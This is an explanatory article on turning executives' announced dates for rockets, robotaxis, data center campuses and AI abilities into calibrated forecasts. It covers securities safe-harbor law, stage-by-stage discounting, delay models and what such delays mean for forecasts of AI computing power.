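Musk's argument works better for the date he gave suppliers, who could lose Tesla's business, than for the dates he gives the public. Nobody lost a contract when the robotaxis didn't arrive in 2020. The students also weren't trying to invent anything, and deadlines help most when people know how to do the work but are putting it off.

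SpaceX's rockets were about 35 months late while other companies' were about 60 months late, even though SpaceX sets much earlier dates. The closest comparison points to a cause other than Musk's ambitious dates, because NASA gave SpaceX and Boeing the same target year for carrying astronauts and SpaceX got there four years before Boeing.

### What the law protects

US law often protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company can defeat such a lawsuit by showing that it labeled the statement as a forecast and named important factors that might make it wrong. Even without those warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. An executive speaking on a call can refer listeners to a written document for the detailed warnings. The safe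 harbor covers statements about capital spending and management's plans as well as revenue, and the law imposes no duty to update a forecast.

The protection doesn't stop the government from suing. It also applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the securities regulator, so xAI could not have used it in 2024. The law excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it wouldn't protect SpaceX's forecast in its 2026 filing that the company would begin deploying AI satellites in orbit "as early as 2028". That wording is still cautious, because it gives no latest date.

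Courts have twice sided with Tesla. In 2018 a judge dismissed a suit over its Model 3 targets, writing that securities laws "do not punish companies for failing to achieve targets", according to the law firm A&O Shearman. An appeals court also rejected the suit in 2021. In 2023 investors sued over Musk's statements about self-driving, and a judge dismissed that case in September 2024.

Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), a law firm's newsletter that also covers the Tesla case, reports that in the second ruling the safe harbor protected Musk's timelines. They were forecasts, and either they came with adequate warnings or the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk knew they were false. The judge dismissed boasts such as "absurdly safe" and "superhuman" as "corporate puffery", meaning claims too vague for an investor to rely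 on, though some accounts give the impression that this label applied to the timelines.

The investors appealed and lost again. The Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) upheld the dismissal that December without relying on the safe harbor. The judges treated at least four of the eight disputed timelines as opinions and found that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk didn't believe them. The court did not accept Musk's large sales of Tesla stock as enough evidence of fraud, partly because he may have needed the money to buy Twitter. In January 2026 the judges refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

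The law can't explain why some promises are kept and others aren't, since the same rules cover Nvidia's cautious forecasts and Tesla's optimistic ones. It may explain how Musk could repeat a missed forecast for a decade with few legal consequences. Northvolt and SVOLT, which promised factories in Europe and China, also missed their targets by a wide margin.

It is still unclear whether Musk believed his self-driving dates. Tesla told California regulators that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", which sounds like a sincere forecast based on the company's own progress. But former employees told the investors' lawyers that Tesla's Autopilot department knew his claims were "exaggerations". The court found their accounts too vague. Tesla's internal engineering forecasts from the time would be the best evidence, but the case ended before investors could demand those documents.

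## How to turn an announced date into a forecast

A forecaster can correct an executive's date without knowing whether the executive believed it. The correction takes five steps and depends on what the company has already built and how similar projects turned out.

1. Rewrite the claim so that anyone could check it. It needs an amount, a unit, a date and a source that will settle the matter.
2. Split the amount by stage: running, under construction, permitted with a power supply, and announced only.
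3. Give each part a chance that it will ever open.
4. Give each part a range of opening dates, taken from projects of the same kind.
5. For each future date, add up the parts:

expected capacity at time *t* = sum of (size × chance that it ever opens × chance that it opens by *t*, if it opens at all).

Steps 3 and 4 are separate because a delayed building eventually adds capacity, while a canceled one never does. A single discount for both will be too large for distant dates or too small for near ones.

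### A 1 GW campus, stage by stage

Suppose Marlow, the imaginary company from the first section, announces on 1 January 2027 that its new campus will reach 1 GW by the end of 2028. All numbers in this example are illustrative. The checkable version of the claim is that Marlow will have 1 GW of facility power running on 31 December 2028, as estimated by Epoch AI.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, already sorts large projects by stage in its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026): those drawing power, those approved to switch on, those with approved grid studies, and those still under review. It measures the first group by each project's peak power draw to date, so a building that has not yet drawn power adds nothing to the total.

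Parts of a project can be at different stages. In November 2026, OpenAI's New Mexico campus had finished buildings but no air permit and no gas. A forecaster should assign each part a stage based on what it still lacks, which puts those buildings at an earlier stage than a half-built site that has power.

| Part of Marlow's campus | Size (MW) | Marlow's date | Chance it ever opens | Four equally likely slip ratios |
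|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 200 | Open now | 1 | |
| Under construction | 300 | End of 2027 | 0.95 | 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 2.2 |
| Permitted, with power | 250 | Mid-2028 | 0.75 | 1.0, 1.4, 1.8, 2.5 |
| Announced only | 250 | End of 2028 | 0.3 | 1.2, 1.7, 2.3, 3.4 |

The 300 MW under construction has an announced lead of 12 months, so its four ratios give opening dates 12, 16, 19 and 26 months away. Three of the four fall before the end of 2028, so this part contributes 300 × 0.95 × 0.75, or 214 MW, to the total for that date.

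| End of | Marlow's plan (MW) | Under construction | Permitted | Announced only | Expected total, with the 200 MW running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 500 | 71 | 0 | 0 | about 270 |
| 2028 | 1,000 | 214 | 47 | 0 | about 460 |
| 2029 | 1,000 | 285 | 141 | 19 | about 640 |
| 2030 | 1,000 | 285 | 188 | 38 | about 710 |

Marlow will probably have a little under half of its promised capacity on the announced date, and the campus will end up at around 750 MW. Applying a single slip ratio of 1.6 to the whole announcement would instead give a forecast of the full 1 GW in March 2030, which is too high for 2030 and leaves earlier years without an estimate.

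The 2028 forecast depends mostly on the buildings already under construction. Doubling the chance that the announced-only part gets built doesn't change the 2028 forecast and adds only 38 MW by 2030. That chance matters much more in a forecast for all of Texas. By April 2026, data centers had asked ERCOT for at least 357 GW, so adding 10 percentage points to the chance that a request becomes a building adds about 36 GW to the forecast, compared with the state's record demand of about 85 GW.

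The totals are averages, and the actual outcome will differ from them. If all of Marlow's unfinished parts need the same substation, a delay to it will make them all late. This shared risk doesn't change the expected total, but it makes results far above or below it more likely.

### Where the chances come from

Utilities and their regulators have the best data on how many announced projects open, because they have to decide how many power lines and plants to build. For its 2025 transmission plan, ERCOT counted projects with signed contracts in full and multiplied the load of those with only an *officer letter* by 55.4% (Haesler, 2025, *2025 RTP Load Update*). In an officer letter, a utility executive attests that a project will probably connect although nobody has signed an agreement (Texas RE, 2026). ERCOT multiplied the load of data centers in this group by a further 49.8%, so a 100 MW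 data center became 27.6 MW.

In Georgia, the consultancy LEI assumed that 25% of new data center load due in 2025–2027 would drop out, and 37% of the load due later, because customers who have to wait may go to another state. That implies chances of 0.75 and 0.63 that the load will not drop out. Georgia Power, the state's main utility, estimates the chance that each project will sign a contract. It also assumes that experienced data center operators will use a larger share of the power they announce than developers with little experience or no tenant, according to *Direct Testimony* by Trokey, Drugan and Pol for the staff of the state's utility regulator.

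Marlow's 0.3 for the announced-only part is much higher than the rate in the Texas queue, where SemiAnalysis considers 311 of the 357 GW phantom demand. Marlow already has 200 MW running on the same land, which most of those applicants don't.

### Three delay models

For step 4, a forecaster needs a rule that estimates the actual lead from the announced one. New Space Economy fitted three such rules to SpaceX's eight finished flight-hardware milestones. One multiplies the announced lead, one adds a fixed delay, and the third, quoted in the last section, does both.

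| Announced lead | 2.53 × lead | Lead + 2.63 years | 1.96 × lead + 1.13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1 year | 2.5 years | 3.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 years | 5.1 years | 4.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 5 years | 12.7 years | 7.6 years | 10.9 years |

The three rules give nearly the same forecast for a lead of about 1.7 years, which is typical of SpaceX, but very different forecasts for much shorter or longer leads. The combined rule fits the eight milestones best, with a typical error of 0.82 years, compared with 0.96 for the multiple and 1.12 for the fixed delay. It was bound to, because it includes the other two as special cases.

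New Space Economy therefore refitted the rules to the six promises made before 2020 and used them to predict the dates of two later ones, Starship's first launch and the first booster catch. The fixed delay went from worst to best, with a median error of six months, compared with ten for the combined rule and thirteen for the multiple. Two cases are far too few to show which rule is most accurate, and the result depends on how the first promise is scored. If it was for Starship to reach orbit, which took until September 2026, all three predictions were more than two years too early.

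The cause of a delay is a useful guide to whether a forecast should multiply the announced schedule or add a fixed amount of time to it. Multiplying suits projects whose engineers are still finding out how much work there is, because larger projects have more undiscovered work. Adding a fixed amount suits projects held up by a single obstacle, such as a permit hearing or a late transformer, that takes about as long for a small site as for a large one.

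Delays at data centers under construction seem closer to a fixed number of months than to a fixed multiple of the schedule. The gigawatt sites that Epoch AI tracked had much higher slip ratios when counted from its November 2025 forecasts than from the start of construction, but the delay was the same either way, with a median of about four months. For a site with its roofs on, adding four to six months is probably safer than multiplying by a slip ratio.

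If a company gives no date, the forecaster can start from construction times. The sites Epoch AI tracks have taken between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues note that the process can take more than four years when counted from the land purchase.

### Using overdue promises

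The *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, a method from survival statistics, is the standard way to include overdue promises in a record. It goes through the slip ratios in order and, at each one, calculates the share of the remaining unfinished projects that finished at that point.

Suppose five similar projects have slip ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0, plus one that is overdue and has reached 1.6.

- At 1.2, one of five projects finishes, leaving 80% unfinished.
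- At 1.5, one of the remaining four finishes, leaving 60%.
- At 1.6, the overdue project drops out of the count. Nobody knows when it will finish, so the 60% doesn't change.
- At 2.0, one of the remaining two finishes, leaving 30%.

The median slip ratio is 2.0, the point at which the unfinished share first falls below half. Dropping the overdue project would give a median of 1.75, and counting it as finished today would give 1.6.

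New Space Economy did this for SpaceX's new vehicles, and the median rose only from 3.09 to 3.19. However, it counted Mars flights as overdue, although SpaceX had abandoned most of them. The estimator assumes that overdue projects will eventually finish much as the others did, so abandoned projects belong in step 3, where they lower the chance that a project ever opens.

A forecaster can also update the forecast for a project that is already late. Four of SpaceX's seven new vehicles and flight milestones had slip ratios above 2.5 (3.1, 3.2, 3.8 and 4.5). If a new SpaceX rocket has already used 2.5 times its announced lead, the median forecast rises from about 3 to 3.5 times that lead.

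### AI satellites "as early as 2028"

Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's May 2026 share-offering filing included a plan to begin deploying satellites for AI computing "as early as 2028". A forecaster can restate this as a checkable claim that SpaceX will have at least one satellite in orbit that was built for AI computing and is running AI computations. The filing gives no latest date, so the forecaster also has to choose a day in 2028 to start from.

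| Delay model | If 2028 means 1 January | If 2028 means 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Lead × 3 | March 2031 | March 2034 |
| Lead × 2.53 | June 2030 | January 2033 |
| Lead + 2.63 years | August 2030 | August 2031 |
| 1.96 × lead + 1.13 years | September 2030 | August 2032 |

A ratio of 3, roughly the median for SpaceX's new vehicles, gives a forecast of early 2031 on the reading that favors the company. New Space Economy uses a ratio of 2.75 and gets late 2030, and the middle half of its range runs from early 2030 to late 2031. Choosing a different day can move the date by three years, compared with at most nine months in the first column for choosing a different model.

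The next table converts the first reading into probabilities, using SpaceX's seven slip ratios. Seven cases can't justify a forecast of 0% or 100%, so the count includes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a correction known as Laplace's rule. The table also assumes, for illustration, a 90% chance that SpaceX ever launches such a satellite.

| By the end of | Slip ratio needed | Past cases at or below it | Chance if it happens at all | Overall chance |
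|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.6 | 0 of 7 | 11% | 10% |
| 2030 | 2.9 | 3 of 7 | 44% | 40% |
| 2032 | 4.1 | 6 of 7 | 78% | 70% |

A first satellite doesn't have to make money, so the 90% may be reasonable even though the same filing warned that orbital AI computing "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Gizmodo, which cites Reuters. Google plans to launch two test satellites carrying its own AI chips by early 2027, and Blue Origin has applied to fly 51,600 data center satellites, The Next Web reported. The chance of a gigawatt in orbit would be much lower, and a forecaster should estimate it separately.

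New Space Economy argued in June that Starship was the main risk to the plan, since SpaceX can already buy the chips. According to the filing, Starship was expected to begin carrying payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, and in November it carried 26 satellites. A forecaster in December 2026 should therefore move the median somewhat earlier, perhaps to the first half of 2030. But the planned satellites are the first of their kind. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, told Scientific American that they look much larger and more complicated than Starlink satellites, and that more elaborate cooling adds ways to fail.

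In August Musk gave an earlier date than the filing, as Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*. He expected the first satellites in the last quarter of 2027 and "significant scale" in 2028, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Маск прогнозує запуск орбітального дата-центру SpaceX на кінець 2027 року* (2026). The end of 2027 and the start of 2028 are a day apart, but a ratio of 3 gives September 2030 when counted from August and March 2031 when counted from the filing, because Musk spoke three months later and so shortened the announced lead by three months. To avoid this, a forecaster should measure the lead from the first promise. New Space Economy adds that a project on its third or fourth announced date deserves more suspicion than one on its first.

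### Why a late speaker can still be informative

Someone who is nearly always late can still provide strong evidence that a thing will happen. Bayes' rule shows why. In its odds form,

odds after the claim = odds before × (chance of the claim if the thing will happen ÷ chance of the claim if it won't).

Suppose, again for illustration, that 5% of companies of a certain kind will ever build a gigawatt campus. Suppose also that 90% of the companies that will build one announce it beforehand, and that 5% of the others announce one too. Builders are therefore 18 times as likely to announce, so an announcement multiplies the odds by 18, from 1:19 to 18:19. That raises the chance from 5% to 49%.

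If only a fifth of the campuses that get built open on time, the announcement raises the chance of an on-time opening from 1% to about 10%. The announced date is probably wrong, but the announcement is still the best single piece of evidence about the campus. The ratio depends only on how often the speaker announces things that never happen, so lateness doesn't affect it.

That frequency varies by subject, even for one speaker. SpaceX eventually flew the Falcon Heavy, Crew Dragon and Starship, all years late, but it has flown none of the Mars missions that Musk announced. A date from Musk is therefore good evidence that SpaceX will eventually fly a new rocket, but much weaker evidence that it will fly a mission to Mars.

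Claims that are easy to make also carry little information. If developers who will never build still announce a campus 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5 and the chance that the campus gets built rises only from 5% to 7%. Requests for grid connections have roughly this problem. Repeating a claim adds very little, since an executive who promised robotaxis last year would probably promise them again whether or not they were close. A signed contract with a penalty is stronger evidence, because few companies sign one for a building they don't expect to need.

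### Small samples

A multiplier based on seven or eight rockets is imprecise. New Space Economy resampled its data 20,000 times and estimated that the median ratio for all eight milestones was between 2.23 and 3.48, so a forecaster should publish a range of years rather than a month.

However, taking an announced date at face value also assumes a ratio (1), and the sample is large enough to reject it. If SpaceX's new vehicles had been equally likely to be early or late, the chance of all seven being late would be 1 in 128.

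Very small samples need a different treatment. New Space Economy had only one data center, the first Colossus, with a ratio of 0.17. It used *shrinkage*, which pulls an estimate toward the average of all the groups, and pulls harder when the group is small. This raised the figure for data centers to 0.59, which is an improvement but still far too optimistic, because an average across groups can't make up for the missing data center cases. Abilene came in at about 1.3, and Colossus was the only large campus in the earlier sections with a ratio near or below 0.59.

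### Discounting twice

Discounting a number that somebody has already discounted will produce a forecast that is too low. Nvidia's revenue forecasts are already cautious, and so was TSMC's 2024 date for its first Arizona factory. Analysts' forecasts contain discounts too. Knuhtsen and colleagues move speculative projects to 2028 or later, and Epoch AI lists a planned site only if it sees a significant chance of completion.

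The 55.4% figure in the Texas discounts already includes some delay. It is the share of load due in 2024 under officer letters that was in service by February 2025, so the missing 44.6% includes late projects as well as abandoned ones. ERCOT's adjusted forecast at first also pushed dates back by 180 days, according to S&P Global, but Haesler's version for the transmission plan removed that shift.

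Other forecasters may still be counting the delay twice. Utility Dive reported that the consultancy Ascend assumes both delays and a 55.4% success rate, and expects Texas demand to be 120 GW in 2030. ERCOT's adjusted forecast was 138 GW, and utilities had reported a total of 208 GW.

The 49.8% discount measures how much power data centers used relative to what they had requested. It is useful for planning a grid, but applying it to computing power would be a mistake, because a site can be full of chips and still use less power than it requested.

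Discounting once may also not be enough. Georgia Power adjusts its forecast for risk, but its near-term forecast has fallen with almost every update.

| Forecast | Summer peak demand in 2027 (MW) |
|---|---|
| 2023 update | 20,633 |
| 2025 budget | 20,552 |
| February 2025 | 20,000 |
| 2026 budget | 19,796 |

Trokey and colleagues attribute most of the latest cut to large data centers. Part of the cut comes from the company's stricter risk adjustments and part from canceled projects. According to Megaproject, 33 data center projects totaling 11,332 MW have left the utility's pipeline since the 2023 update. Staff at the Georgia Public Service Commission found in a filing that large loads were still coming in below the forecast.

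A forecaster can avoid both errors by basing the discount on the past accuracy of the forecasts being discounted. If an analyst's adjusted forecasts have run 5% too high, the right discount is 5%, however unreliable the original announcements were.

### Executives who learn

Forecasts based on past ratios will be too pessimistic for a company that has become better at forecasting. SpaceX's Falcon launches are a good test of this. The table discounts each year's target in two ways, using the average delivered fraction for every year since 2016 and the average for only the last two years.

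| Year | SpaceX's target | Discounted by all earlier years | Discounted by the last two years | Launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 52 | 33 | 35 | 61 |
| 2023 | 100 | 72 | 91 | 96 |
| 2024 | 144 | 108 | 153 | 134 |
| 2025 | 170 | 131 | 161 | 165 |

Both discounts gave forecasts that were far too low in 2022, when SpaceX improved. The two-year average recovered quickly, but the full average was still more than 30 launches too low in 2025. From 2023, SpaceX's own target was slightly more accurate than either. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to recent results, but only those for the same kind of promise, because SpaceX's Starship targets did not become more accurate when its Falcon targets did.

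Only results show that an executive has learned to forecast more accurately. Tesla sounded more cautious about robotaxis in 2026, but the three Musk promises due this month still look likely to fail.

### Evidence that should override the average

When little is known about a project, the average for its class is a starting point. Knuhtsen and colleagues list four signs that a project is real: control of the site, equipment on order, a signed grid agreement, and a building under construction. Forecasters should use these signs to decide when to move part of a campus from one stage to another.

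Satellite images can also show that an announced date is impossible. SynMax uses the time past projects took after each visible milestone to estimate an earliest and a median opening date for each project. On the September 2025 list, nearly all the projects with announced dates before the earliest estimate were late, by an average of 282 days. Where the announced date fell between the earliest and the median estimate, 79% of the capacity was late, by an average of 106 days. By subtraction, only about 0.3 GW of the 3.5 GW with dates after the median estimate was late. So a plausible date calls for a much smaller discount than the 50% suggested by the whole list.

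The most useful parts of a site to check are the ones that arrive last. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of the year. The walls went up fast, and in September an executive said the first 50 MW building was about to be delivered. But in a December image, Knuhtsen and colleagues saw that half of that building's chillers were not yet in place. About 25 MW was running at the end of the year, a delivered fraction of 0.25.

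Equipment orders matter most where waiting lists are long. The original permit application for one of the New Mexico power plants listed 34 turbines of two types, "depending on availability for purchase". A developer that hasn't chosen its turbines can't have a firm opening date, even if it has given investors one.

A missing permit is more useful for forecasting than a granted one. A site can't legally run its gas plant without an air permit, so the plant can't start before the earliest possible permit decision. Having the permit removes only one cause of delay, and SynMax notes that developers file for permits on projects that never break ground. The same is true of other signs of progress. Epoch AI had images of all five of its gigawatt sites under construction and still forecast every one too early.

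Averages can also go out of date. Completion rates from 2022 to 2024, for example, don't reflect risks that arose later. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that after the November 2026 midterm elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned American data centers faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

In May 2026, ERCOT's unadjusted demand forecast for 2032 reached 368 GW, more than four times the state's record demand. ERCOT offered regulators two corrections in its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026). One would scale the forecast by the share of recent projects that had switched on as expected, and the other would count only projects that met a set of eligibility criteria. ERCOT recommended the second, although it would take until mid-August. In August, ERCOT asked for more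 time to check which projects qualified, and it warned in its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) that the forecast would be late.

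## What the discount changes in forecasts of computing power and AI progress

AI computing power grows so fast that even a short delay leaves a large gap between the plan and what exists on a given date. If the total doubles every *D* months and every project opens *d* months late, the world has on each date only what the plan promised for *d* months earlier:

share of the planned level = 2^(−*d*/*D*).

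| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| 6 months | 55% | 63% | 66% |
| 12 months | 30% | 40% | 44% |
| 24 months | 9% | 16% | 19% |

If computing power is planned to double every nine months, a buildout that runs a year late will have 60% less than planned at any given time, but will reach each planned level just twelve months late. For most questions about AI, the delay is the more useful measure. The length of the delay implied by a shortfall depends on the growth rate. Having half the promised amount means being nine months behind at this rate, but more than seven years behind in an industry that grows 10% a year.

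The formula assumes a fixed delay. If every project instead took 1.3 times as long as planned, counted from a common starting date, capacity would double every 11.7 months rather than every 9. After three years, planned capacity would be 16 times the starting level. Actual capacity would be 11.8 times that level with a fixed delay of four months, and 8.4 times if projects took 1.3 times as long as planned. Delays at the gigawatt sites that Epoch AI tracked looked more like the fixed delay.

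Delays rarely affect all planned capacity. If half of all capacity always arrives six months late and the rest is on time, the total is 81% of the plan, less than three months behind.

### How fast the total is growing

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | 2.6× | About 9 months | Year to mid-2026 |
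| Record IT power at one site | 2.3× | 10 months | Since mid-2024 |
| Record computing power at one site | 3.3× | 7 months | Since August 2024 |

All four are Epoch AI estimates. Growth has slowed since 2023, when the computing power sold each quarter rose roughly sixfold in a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Shipments of Google's chips have meanwhile sped up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

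The choice of growth rate matters about as much as the delays do. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that installed capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022. At that rate, 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become about 50 million a year later. At the more recent rate of 2.6×, they would become 39 million. The difference equals three months of growth, the same as a three-month delay at every site in the world.

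The record for computing power at one site has grown faster than the record for electricity because newer chips do more computation per watt. The two doubling times imply that computation per watt improves by about 1.4× a year. A building that opens a year late may therefore recover part of the loss by using better chips than planned, unless its owner had already bought the original chips.

### Why the total is easier to forecast than a site

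When a data center is late and demand for chips exceeds supply, as it has since 2023, the supplier can sell that building's chips to another customer, or the owner can install them at another site. Most AI chips belong to companies that have other sites. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. AI developers also divide their work among sites. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of at least five large sites in four states, belonging to Amazon and SpaceX.

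Epoch AI's five gigawatt-scale sites and SynMax's project list fit this argument. In both, the individual dates were much less accurate than the total. The five-site comparison makes the total look slightly more accurate than it was, because four of the sites had extra months to catch up by the end of July 2026.

Neither test proves that chips moved from one site to another. Chip sales are more relevant, because they kept growing at about 2.5× a year while all five sites missed their dates. Some of the chips sold may still be in warehouses, but companies with many idle chips would probably order fewer. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply capacity, which also makes a large stock of idle chips unlikely.

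But this argument does not hold if a single shortage, such as a lack of turbines or transformers, delays every site at once. Chips need a building with power, and very little data center space is vacant, so the chips could not be installed elsewhere and the total would be late too.

The size of the largest site is also easier to forecast than which site it will be. Amazon reached the first gigawatt of facility power only about two months later than Epoch AI had forecast, while two of the other four sites still haven't reached a gigawatt. With several candidates, the first to reach a given size will usually be less late than the typical one.

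Lists of actual buildings tend to understate future computing power, while executives' promises tend to overstate it. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for 2028 is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power that May. Reaching that from the record of 946 MW in June 2026 implies a doubling time of about 18 months, compared with ten in the recent past. If the record kept to its recent trend, it would be around 4,600 MW by May 2028. The list omits buildings that nobody has started, and SpaceX can put one up in about five months. If Musk's latest promise for Colossus 2 came true, that site would pass 2,263 MW in January 2027. A forecaster can therefore treat the list as close to a minimum for 2028 and the sum of announcements as far above the maximum.

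### Forecasts that rely on build plans

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes how AI could go from useful assistant to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its estimates of computing power come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which based them largely on companies' stated plans.

Dean multiplied growth of 1.35× a year from better chips by 1.65× a year from more of them, which gives about 2.25×. He based the second rate on suppliers' plans. TSMC intended to expand advanced packaging by 1.6× a year. Dean expected it to reach 2×, then divided by 1.2 because newer packaging is harder to make. The same steps gave the same rate for high-bandwidth memory. To estimate each owner's share of the chips, he took the 2025 budgets that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had announced and estimated how much of each would go to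 AI servers.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Estimate from sales data |
|---|---|---|
| Installed total, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 18 | 15 to 17 |
| Installed total, end of 2026 (million H100-equivalents) | 40 | 39 to 44, if growth stays at 2.6× |
| Power for AI data centers, end of 2025 | 15 GW | Over 10 GW |

The lower figure for 2025 and the power estimate are both minimums from Epoch AI's chip sales data, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to 8 January 2026. The higher figure, 17.1 million, is from Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), and probably describes about the same time. By the delay formula, the world was one to three months behind Dean's forecast, a very good result for a forecast that depended on so many announcements.

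Some of his inputs were much less accurate than the total. He thought a wafer shortage was very unlikely to limit AI chips within three years, but wafers were scarce by 2026. He also expected worldwide spending on AI data centers to be $600 billion in 2026. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone now forecast about $730 billion of capital spending, although not all of it is for AI. If the computing total ends the year near 40 million, each dollar will have bought less computing power than he expected, which fits the higher component prices that Microsoft reported.

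Dean was right not to discount the companies' budgets, since Google, Amazon and Meta all spent more than they had budgeted in 2025. Discounting those budgets as one might discount a predicted rocket launch date would have made the forecast worse.

For a report on AI in 2030 that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI instead extended past trends in computing power, electricity and data, then checked whether any shortage would stop them. It judged that each bottleneck it examined could probably be overcome. This method uses build plans only to confirm that a trend is possible, so one canceled campus hardly affects the forecast. The forecast could still be wrong if the trend changes, as it did for chip sales after 2023.

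Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that a training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, and this also looks likely to hold despite delays. Colossus 2 had 1.475 million in late November 2026. If the capacity of the largest single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach 2.5 million around May 2027. Even with a six-month delay, that would be within the two years.

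A forecast for a single company needs more care than one for the world's total. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity in 2025 and internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 GW by the end of 2027, the example Epoch AI uses, would mean growing 2.5× a year, slower than the 3× a year from 2023 to 2025. If OpenAI's sites open six months late on average, it will have about 7.6 GW instead, still four times its 2025 capacity. The delay would change OpenAI's position against its rivals more than it would change the world's total capacity.

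### Executives' dates for AI abilities

Executives also announce when AI will gain particular abilities. The few such promises that have come due don't fit the discount well, even though they were about systems nobody had built before.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might write essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't specify whose code. For the world's programmers, the forecast was wrong in September 2025. It was closer for Anthropic's own code. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If they still wrote as much by hand as before, AI wrote seven-eighths of it, or 88%. They probably wrote less by hand, so Anthropic had very likely reached 90% by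 then, which makes its slip ratio 2.6 or lower.

In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI had an internal goal of an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might totally fail. Outsiders can't score the intern goal cleanly because nobody defined the intern's duties, but OpenAI probably met it on time or nearly so. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month. Spending doesn't measure research output, but such sustained growth would be unlikely if the agents weren't useful.

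The best evidence on AI-assisted research comes from Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up, a larger contribution than most interns make.

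The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

Musk's forecast did worst. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Few people would have described the models of December 2025 that way, and in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Models have since become far better, and someone who counts only tasks with clear answers might argue that he is now right. If he isn't, the slip ratio is already above 1.5.

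| Promise | Made | Due | Result | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Very likely true at Anthropic by mid-2026 | At most 2.6 at Anthropic |
| Altman: AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Probably met, but undefined | About 1 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed | Over 1.5, if still unmet |

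Three well-known statements can't establish an average, and their wording is open to interpretation. But they do suggest that the SpaceX multiplier of about 3 would be too high for forecasts of AI abilities.

The AI Futures Project has applied a discount of this kind to its own scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the forecast pace, which corresponds to a slip ratio of 1.5. Computing power was mostly on pace, but AI abilities lagged. The scenario had expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. The group calculated that, if the 65% pace continued, the advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027.

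By November the pace had changed. The scenario had AI speeding up software research by 1.9× at the end of 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's twofold speed-up as several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He may be right, because METR measured the pace of all progress, including the part that comes from growing computing power, so software research alone may have sped up by more than 2×. But METR's lower estimates would put events close to the scenario or behind it.

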